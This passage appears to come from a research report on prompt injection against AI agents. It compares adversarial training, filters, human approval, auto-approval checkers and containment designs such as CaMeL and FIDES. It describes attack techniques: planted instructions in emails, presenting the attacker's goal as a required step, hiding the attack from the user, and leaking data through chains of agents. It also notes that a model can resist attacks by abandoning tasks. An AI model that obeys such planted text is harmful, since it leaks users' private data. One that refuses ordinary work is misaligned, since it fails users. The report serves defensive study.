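One explanation is that attacks are still rare. Google argues that criminals weigh effort against reward, and that prompt injection used to be difficult and unreliable. Even an agent that obeyed the planted text often failed to complete the harmful task. Criminals also already know how to use older methods, such as fake login pages. Google found almost no use of the methods published in 2025, which supports this explanation because criminals could easily have copied them. Google expects attacks to increase as agents become more capable and attackers use AI to automate their work.

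Attackers also have more to steal than they used to. According to a 2026 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, cited by TechRadar, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

The other explanation is that victims seldom notice or report attacks. The hostile email in EchoLeak could include an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and ShadowLeak sent data from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's employer couldn't see it. Microsoft or another vendor may say it knows of no attacks on its customers, but how much that shows depends on how well the vendor can detect them.

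The Cline case shows how easily a theft can go unrecorded. The company first learned that a token had been misused because the thief published something with it. Otherwise, Cline would have gone on believing that it had revoked every credential. Bargury could recover the planted title only because an outside archive had saved it. Even when a theft is discovered, a company might record it as a stolen token and never mention the agent.

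The known thefts are also the kind that outsiders can investigate, because GitHub activity, posts on X and cryptocurrency transfers leave public records. If someone stole a bank statement through an inbox assistant, the evidence would be in a private mailbox and a vendor's logs, and the victim might never connect a later fraud with an email they hadn't opened.

Both explanations are probably right, for different kinds of attack. Two separate searches of the public web found very little serious data theft, so mass seeding of web pages for that purpose was probably rare up to early 2026. Neither search covered email, shared documents or calendar invitations, which an attacker would use to reach an office assistant. Google and Microsoft run both mailboxes and assistants, so they could look for planted text in messages and check what the assistant did after reading it, but they would have to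 search their customers' private mail to do so.

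## Do training, filters and human approval stop the attacks?

Training, filters and human approval all stop some attacks, but none reliably stops an attacker who can see what failed and try again. Each depends on a judgement about whether text or an action is suspicious. Training relies on the model to make that judgement, filtering relies on a separate system, and human approval relies on the user.

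The inbox assistant could have all three defences. A filter might flag the stranger's email before the model reads it. If the filter missed it, the model's training might lead it to reject the request for a bank statement because it came from a stranger. If the model complied anyway, the user might refuse when asked to approve sending the statement.

### Training against simulated attacks

Developers call the ranking of instructions by source, described earlier, an instruction hierarchy. To make a model follow it when attacked, they use adversarial training, which exposes the model to attacks and rewards it for resisting them. This requires many good attacks, because a model trained on a small set may learn to recognise only those, but people are slow to write new ones.

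OpenAI's solution was to train another model, GPT-Red, to write the attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a training process called self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks improve together. Each round works roughly like this:

1. A defending model starts an ordinary task, such as searching a mailbox, and the software pauses it just before it reads something an outsider could have written.
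2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting private data sent to an outside address, and writes text for that one place.
3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, sees how it responds, and revises them.
4. Software rejects the final attack if it breaks the rules, for example by changing files that only the user could edit.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

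The attacker tended to settle on one kind of attack when it faced a single defender, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of its recent GPT-5 models.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a test of the attacker GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the Gray Swan competition's scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, and human attackers succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use.

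OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One kind of attack imitates the model's own reasoning, like the forged text in Ye and colleagues' jailbreak experiment. In a test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. This result partly answers Ye and colleagues' objection that developers have to anticipate each new attack, because GPT-Red found this kind without anyone describing it.

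GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but the inbox assistant mainly faces indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the three versions of GPT-5.6 failed on 2.94% to 3.77% of indirect injections.

In a harder test, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on kinds of task left out of training. It resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. The improvement therefore carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but far from completely. GPT-Red was also trained less on images and on attacks spread over several turns. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved".

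#### Why more attacks may not help

Attacks from a more successful attacker are not necessarily better for training a model to resist new ones. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on a small open model. During training, PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of its attempts and RL-Hammer in 33.39%. The researchers then trained the model separately on each attacker's successes and tried three new attacks. But the strongest one worked 47.5% of the time against the model trained with PISmith and only 27.5% of the time against the model trained with RL-Hammer.

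He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it earns more reward by rewording the trick than by looking for another. Training on thousands of reworded attacks may then fix only one weakness. Their system, PIPETTE, rewards an attacker for successes that its earlier tricks can't explain. Adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0% to 10% of the time against models trained this way, and the models still did ordinary tasks about as well as before.

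A model can learn to resist attacks by abandoning tasks, so it also matters how well it does ordinary work. An assistant that stopped work whenever an email looked odd would rarely leak anything, but one strange message could keep the user from getting a summary. A model can refuse a jailbreak outright, but when it faces an injection it has to ignore part of a document and still use the rest.

### Filters that look for planted instructions

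A filter, or classifier, is a separate model that labels text as safe or suspicious. Developers can run it on everything a tool returns before the agent reads it, and block or remove whatever it flags. They don't have to retrain the main model, so filters are easy to add and many companies sell them.

Within days of naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) argued in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* that using one model to check the text going into another was the wrong way to solve the problem. Such a filter is also a model that processes the attacker's text, so the attacker can write text that it misclassifies.

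Filtering is difficult because a filter often has to classify text without access to the user's request. A message saying that company policy requires staff to delete a temporary file after rescheduling a meeting could be genuine. A filter strict enough to block it will also block a lot of ordinary office mail.

### The Attacker Moves Second

Researchers had usually tested defences like these against a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises to get past each defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

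Their automated attacks repeat a loop. The attacker writes text to plant, tests it against the defended system, scores how close it came to working, and uses the scores to write the next attempt. In one version of the loop, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts. In another, the attacking model learns from the scores through reinforcement learning. A third uses the target model's internal calculations to choose changes, but the researchers found it less reliable. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

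Ten of the 12 defences were for prompt injection:

| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95%, against as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| Trains the model on example attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96%, against 2% for fixed attacks |
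| Trains the model on example attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Filters text with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filters text with a separate model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Gives a model a secret test that planted text should disrupt | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Runs the agent again without the user's request, and looks for repeated actions | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

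The other two defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were designed to stop jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks got past them at least 96% of the time. The original evaluations of most of the 12 defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

The attacks that worked tended to present the attacker's goal as part of the user's task, for example as a step the agent had to complete first. Repeating the user's request didn't help because the model treated the extra step as necessary to fulfill that request.

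On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search method succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers together succeeded in all of them. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either.

These rates don't predict how often a criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they gave attackers plenty of computing power and many tries. When attacking filters, the automated attacker also saw the filter's confidence score, which a stranger sending email wouldn't see. They tested each defence with models that are now out of date. The study mainly shows that a low success rate for old attacks is very weak evidence that a defence works.

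Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as part of a defence because they can block unsophisticated attacks. Filters could be useful against the crude text that makes up most planted instructions on the web, but less useful against attackers as skilled as the EchoLeak researchers.

### Newer tests

A weaker attacker can still get past filters. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated attacker that had only six rounds of revision and received only the success rate of each attempt, with no information about which defence it faced. With an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. With another filter, DataFilter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Newer models did better, partly because they resisted more of the attacks themselves. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 4.6%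 of the adapted attacks got past both PIGuard and the model.

PIGuard and Protect AI's filter also removed harmless text that the agents needed, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half.

Ma and colleagues found that an attack's success also depends on what the user asks for. With PIGuard in place, adapted attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified exactly what to do, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. If a user asks the inbox assistant to "deal with my email", acting on requests in email becomes part of its task, so a planted request needn't look out of place. Users can reduce this risk by naming the action they want, though this makes the agent somewhat less convenient.

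*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a longer test, in which an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence setups, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked all the planted secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer. The only defence that worked was ordinary code that checked each reply before releasing it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

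#### Stronger attackers against stronger models

By autumn 2026, the newest models resisted most public collections of attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether this meant the problem was solved. They used 16 attacking agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Each agent could test 20 attacks on the target, for a total of 320 per scenario.

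Gemini 4 Argon, from Google's newest family of models, was the most resistant target. When the attacking agents used the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon resisted the first 150 tests in all 100 scenarios. When they used Argon itself, the target resisted the first 150 tests in 87 scenarios and all 320 in 66. The open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted the attacks in only one scenario.

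The attacker's goal in these scenarios was an unrelated and usually harmless action, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the agent was booking a tutor, so the results don't measure data theft. The researchers chose such goals to test whether a model resists planted instructions, separately from whether it is reluctant to do harm. A model that follows a harmless planted instruction might still refuse to forward a bank statement. Google had also switched off the defences that normally surround its models.

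The change in rates from one attacker to another matters more than any single rate. A test with the weaker attacker would have given Argon a perfect score. An attacker that could learn from earlier successes did better still. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35% of scenarios when Argon's agents started each one without stored strategies, but only 5% when they could collect strategies across scenarios. Testing an agent today therefore tells a developer little about how it will do against next year's attackers, unless the model or its defences improve as well.

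Hofer and colleagues provide some counterevidence. In their AgentDojo tests, automated attacks succeeded against GPT-5 about 5% of the time. Attacks developed on small open models didn't work on it, so a criminal may need to practise on the target model itself. Some of the models they tried as attackers also refused to write injections. However, the researchers used a weaker attack method than Kurakin's team, which may partly explain the low success rate.

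### Asking the user to approve actions

Approval prompts can stop a misled agent just before it does harm, if the user reads them. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running most commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests.

That rate alone doesn't show that people were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. But as of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created rules that approved some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts turned off.

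Anthropic tested people's attention more directly. Through a research company, it paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

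Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automatic checker, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937, and 110 would still have got through. Testers had approved 800 of the commands that auto mode blocked.

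This result has two main weaknesses. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The study also involved no prompt injection. The software swapped in a dangerous command, so the result shows how well people and the checker recognise danger, not how well they resist an attacker who disguises it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, though the drop in attention over a session is easy to believe.

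A real attack could make the user's decision harder. A misled agent may vouch for the attacker's command, as in Choi and colleagues' tests, or the product may not show the harmful part of a message, as with Copilot Cowork.

Approval may work better when an agent asks less often and about something the user understands. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but they are at least reading it. This suggests that the inbox assistant should show the user the recipient and the attachment before it sends a file to a new address, but should not ask permission to open each email.

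### Replacing the user with an automatic checker

In Claude Code's auto mode, software approves actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its two layers. A filter on what the agent reads adds a warning to suspicious text but doesn't block it. A separate classifier examines proposed actions before they run.

Anthropic gives the classifier that checks an agent's actions only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It withholds the agent's explanations and the web pages and emails the agent has read. Planted text therefore can't address the classifier directly, and a misled agent can't argue that an action is safe. If the user asks for a summary and the agent tries to upload a password file, the classifier can detect the mismatch from the request and the tool call alone.

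This design avoids some of the weaknesses of an ordinary filter, but the attacker still influences the action the classifier judges. The classifier also skips some actions to save time, including reading files and editing those inside the current project.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision on each action it examines, then checks more carefully any action it would block. In Anthropic's tests, the second check reduced the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of simulated data thefts that got through from 1.8% to 5.7%. The full process missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

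Anthropic later had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the checker, and used the results to improve it. The checker's miss rate on Apollo's simulated attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples it had studied.

#### The Trajectory Labs test

The tester study left open how auto mode handles prompt injection, so Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test it. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times per model. The attacks' goals included stealing private data and committing financial fraud. In auto mode, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded.

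Auto mode can account for only a little of this protection. With all approval checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the checker had almost nothing left to stop. The effect of a checker is easier to see in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without approval checks and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer.

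Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7 rather than the models in the results, so the test was closer to one with fixed attacks than to the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues recommend. Ten runs of one scenario are less informative than ten different scenarios. Even if every scenario were independent, the true failure rate across similar scenarios could be as high as about 4% under the statistical rule used earlier.

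Anthropic paid for the Trajectory Labs study and chose to publish it, so another group should repeat the test, with attackers who can practise against auto mode. Anthropic's role is no reason to think that Trajectory Labs misreported the results. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the independent researcher Johann Rehberger later got harmful code past auto mode in small trials, though not by a classic prompt injection.

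### What failure rate is acceptable?

Willison and Anthropic agree on many of these facts but judge them by different standards. Willison wrote in 2025 that vendors often advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, and that in web security this is "very much a failing grade". The same objection applies to a filter that catches 99%, because an attacker who can test messages beforehand will find one that gets through and send it.

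Anthropic compares the checker with the person it replaces. Before the company published its results, its employee Cat Wu told Willison that the risks from prompt injection and data theft were "far lower than the average human reviewer". On this view, a checker that misses 11% of dangerous commands is preferable to people who miss 86%.

Anthropic's standard applies to people who already use a coding agent and are deciding whether to switch from approval prompts to the checker. For most users, the evidence supports switching. The case is stronger for those who had turned the prompts off, since they otherwise had no check at all, and weaker for someone who reads every request carefully. Anthropic still recommends human review of important changes to live systems.

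Willison's standard is for judging whether it is safe to give an agent private data when someone may be trying to steal it. An average failure rate is a reasonable guide to accidents, because an agent that makes a mistake isn't looking for commands that the checker misses. It can't establish that the agent is safe from an attacker who is looking for those commands, so the checker's 11% failure rate matters much more than its size suggests.

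In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but wanted more independent confirmation that it stops prompt injection. Anthropic has continued to extend auto mode, and announced in October that it would become the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. Independent confirmation is more pressing there because many of those users are not programmers and may connect the apps to their mail and files.

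Kurakin and colleagues also conclude that developers shouldn't rely on training alone. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) goes further and treats prompt injection as a permissions problem to be solved by limits outside the model. It warns, though, that these limits have rarely been tested against adaptive attacks either. In response to the auto mode results, Willison looked harder for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that an attacker could misuse.

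## Can an application be built so that a deceived model cannot leak data?

An application can stop a deceived model from sending private data to a stranger if ordinary software controls every outbound channel and enforces the right rules. The application will usually complete fewer tasks as a result, and it can still give its user wrong answers.

Training, filters and human approval aim to make successful deception rarer. The designs in this section assume it will still happen sometimes. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard while both the agent and its defences depend on current language models, so they look for narrower agents that are still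 useful.

### Removing one part of the lethal trifecta

Data theft requires private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel, so removing any one of them prevents it. An inbox assistant needs access to the user's private mail, and it couldn't read mail from strangers without taking in untrusted content. It would be more useful without outbound channels than without either of the other two, because it could still search and summarise mail while the user sent the replies. Willison considers outbound channels the easiest part to remove in most products, but the developer has to find every one, including images and shared calendar entries.

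Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. As quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost, the rule applies until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Until then, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

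- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, such as by deleting a file. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar describes the Rule of Two as a generalisation of Willison's idea. An agent that reads strangers' mail and can delete private files breaks the Rule of Two even if it can't send anything out and so doesn't have the trifecta.

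The diagram that accompanies the rule labels every combination of two properties "Safe", which overstates the protection. Cline's issue-reading agent had no access to the publishing credentials, but an attacker apparently reached them through a shared cache. One could fairly count the cache as a sensitive system, which would mean the agent had all three properties, but a developer would have had to notice that the cache led to the credentials before the rule could help.

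The limit to one session can also fail when an agent keeps memory between sessions. If the agent saves notes from a hostile document and reads them the next day, the second session contains untrusted input even if the user opens no outside content. Radware's memory attacks on ChatGPT worked roughly this way.

Evoke Security (2025) objects that an agent with private data and untrusted input may need a person to carry out its actions, which shifts the burden to the user. The objection has some force, since most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. But a person who writes and sends their own reply is probably paying more attention than one who repeatedly clicks "approve".

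### Lockdown Mode

In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode to personal ChatGPT accounts, including free ones, and to self-serve business accounts. The setting is optional and removes most of ChatGPT's outbound channels.

According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT in this mode can read only cached (stored) copies of web pages. Opening a cached copy doesn't send a request to the attacker's server, so data placed in the web address doesn't reach it. ChatGPT may also stop showing images in ordinary answers, and Deep Research and Agent Mode are unavailable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* adds that ChatGPT can't download files for data analysis, and that users can't approve network access for code it writes in Canvas, its editing workspace. Users can still upload files and generate images.

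These limits would have blocked ShadowLeak, which relied on Deep Research, and ZombieAgent, which needed ChatGPT to open the attacker's web addresses. Willison likes the design because fixed rules enforce it, but he points out that offering such a mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

Planted text can still affect ChatGPT's answers in Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI doesn't promise that data can't get out. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes the company as saying that risk may remain through "enabled Apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities, or newly discovered techniques". Apps are probably the most important of these, because an app that can send messages or edit a shared document can itself carry data out.

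How much Lockdown Mode limits users depends on what they want to do. A lawyer who uploads contracts and asks for summaries loses little. Someone who wants ChatGPT to follow today's news will get limited or stale results, and someone who wants it to book a trip can't use Agent Mode at all. Lockdown Mode is restrictive because it blocks a whole channel even when a request contains nothing private. A more selective design has to track which data is private and where it is going.

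### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to limit what untrusted text can do to an agent. Several are simple enough for a small development team to build.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Text in the results can do nothing to the model, but a hostile request can still pick a listed action |
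| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and never sees untrusted text, while another reads that text but has no tools | Change the values that the second model returns |
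| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before it reads any outside data | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the action the model chose before the deletion |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John. Under the second pattern, the model commits to reading the calendar and emailing John. A hostile calendar invitation can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can alter the message John receives.

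The map-reduce pattern suits tasks that divide into many small judgements. If the user wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, a model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can use prompt injection to get a file included, but could have done the same by writing a fake invoice.

Context minimisation addresses a different threat, in which the hostile text is in the user's own prompt. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and try to talk it into a large discount. The software turns the request into a database query, then removes the customer's words before the model presents the result.

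An agent that commits to using only a few harmless-looking tools may still leak data. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case studies, an assistant that tidies a user's files commits to using only the commands for finding and moving them. Planted text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The patterns also make agents less adaptable. For example, a database assistant that never sees its query results can't tell whether they answer the question, so it can't try again if they don't.

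Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. The planning model refers to untrusted text only by a name, such as "email summary 1", and ordinary software substitutes the real text before displaying or sending it. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a weakness in this design and built a system to fix it.

### CaMeL, step by step

An attacker who cannot change an assistant's plan can still corrupt the data the plan uses. In the DeepMind researchers' example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The planning model never sees the notes, so text in them cannot change the plan. But an attacker can deceive the model that reads the notes into returning the attacker's address as Bob's, and the assistant then sends the document there.

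The DeepMind system is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request like this:

1. The planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, has a second model extract Bob's address, and sends a reminder to that address.
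2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the email. It has no tools and has to return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their labels, so the extracted address is as untrusted as the email.
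5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that examines the tool, the values passed to it and their labels. The policy might always allow the assistant to fetch mail, but allow it to send mail only to a trusted address. If the address is unfamiliar, the software can ask the user.

The labels, which Hardy's compiler lacked, let the interpreter check whose data it is using as well as whether the assistant is allowed to send mail. Security researchers call this approach information-flow control. It labels data by origin and sensitivity and uses ordinary code to enforce where the data may go.

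A hostile email can change the address that the quarantined model returns, but not the subject or body of the reminder, which the planning model wrote before the email was opened. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reproduces this kind of design in a small formal language and proves a noninterference theorem, which guarantees that data with one label can't affect results that should be independent of it. In its example, the extracted address keeps its untrusted label until the reminder is sent.

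CaMeL could also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model might be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the planning model would then see the user's requests but not their mail.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

The planning model has to write its program without seeing the data. It needs a description of each tool's output format in advance, and it can't change its approach when an email contains something unexpected. This makes some tasks harder and others impossible.

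Other research teams have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) used an adapted version and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also found that no attacks succeeded, and reports that CaMeL completed about 20% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent and used about five times as many tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than filters and prompt-based defences.

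The model behind the agent strongly affects such results. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran unprotected agents on the same 97 tasks and got completion rates from 22.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 88.7% with GPT-5.5. The completion of only 29 tasks in the SecureClaw test therefore can't be attributed entirely to CaMeL's restrictions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also directly measured how CaMeL affects task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks in which a central agent delegates work to four others. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better models are probably better at writing programs for data they haven't seen, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve.

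Tasks on a computer screen are harder to plan. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches (points where the program chooses between steps), compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The planner has to account in advance for windows and error messages that may never appear.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES applies similar labels but doesn't require a complete program at the start, so the model can choose one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary agent. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list everyone allowed to read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

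When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Only people who could read both pieces may read the result:

readers of the result = readers of the first ∩ readers of the second

If Ana, Ben and Carol may read a memo, and Ben, Carol and Dan may read a report, then only Ben and Carol may read a summary of the two. FIDES can enforce two main rules with these labels. An agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and it may send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

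Under the first rule, one untrusted email in an ordinary agent's context would make all the model's later decisions untrusted, and the agent could then do almost nothing. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted values in a tool's result with names, while leaving the trusted parts visible. The model can pass a hidden value to another tool without reading it.

Sometimes an agent's next step depends on what a hidden value contains. Suppose the user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. FIDES can have a quarantined model read the emails and answer only yes or no. A hostile email could cause a false "yes" and an unwanted calendar entry, but a one-bit answer can't carry a new instruction. The developer can therefore write a policy that lets the agent continue after such an answer.

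Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks each design completed when nobody was attacking. These results are for GPT-4o, with each figure averaged over five runs:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent without policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

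Averaged across the four kinds of task, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. An ordinary agent with the same checks completed 42%, so hiding data recovered some of the loss. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES's lead over that agent grew from 8 points to 16. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

Many of the failures happened because FIDES worked as intended. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is meant to prevent when an outsider could have written the file.

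In the unprotected agent, 152 attacks succeeded, while none succeeded against FIDES with its checks, by the researchers' count. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES. Costa and colleagues inspected the apparent successes by hand and excluded those in which the software had blocked the action, the policy permitted it, or the attack only changed some text. These exclusions are reasonable, but "no attacks succeeded" therefore means that no attack broke the chosen policy.

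### Newer designs

Some successors accept a small failure rate in exchange for more completed tasks. In the system built by Wen and colleagues, a main agent gives each tool call to a separate worker, which reads the outside text and returns only values in a fixed format. This isolation alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.19%, and further checks reduced it to 0.78%. The agent completed 64.36% of ordinary tasks, while an unprotected agent completed 63.54%. The slight improvement may have come from the main agent having less irrelevant text to read.

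AttriGuard reruns each proposed tool call with weakened versions of the outside text and blocks the call if the agent no longer proposes it. It stopped every fixed attack and reduced task completion by about 3%. Against adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 it failed 6.6% of the time, and He, Zhu and colleagues say it offers no proof of security. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, twice as many as CaMeL in the same test, though CaMeL had the lower attack success rate.

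Other successors try to improve CaMeL while keeping its guarantee. CaMeL normally checks each action just before running it, so an agent can do a lot of work before CaMeL blocks the last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the agent's whole program before it starts. The software maps every route the program could take and tests each one against rules such as "never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient". If a route breaks a rule, the software describes the problem to the planning model, which can try another plan. The map simplifies loops, so the check can reject some safe plans.

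#### When several protected agents work together

Peters-Gill and colleagues bypassed CaMeL in a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A central agent had the records summarised and passed the summary to a third agent, which handled messages.

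The first two agents followed their original plans. But the central agent put the summary inside its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's planning model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and emailed it to the attacker.

The fix is to give agents two separate channels for passing information to each other. Instructions go to the next agent's planning model, while anything derived from a tool goes into labelled variables that the planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any request that mixes the two. In AgentDojo tasks adapted for several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and zero with the two channels. On AssetOpsBench, the two channels reduced the share of tasks completed by another 3.2 percentage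 points.

Running CaMeL in each agent still helped without this fix. When Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt the OMNI-LEAK arrangement described earlier with CaMeL in each agent, the attack failed in all five trials, because it needed the database agent to add a step to its own plan, which CaMeL prevented.

### The inbox assistant rebuilt

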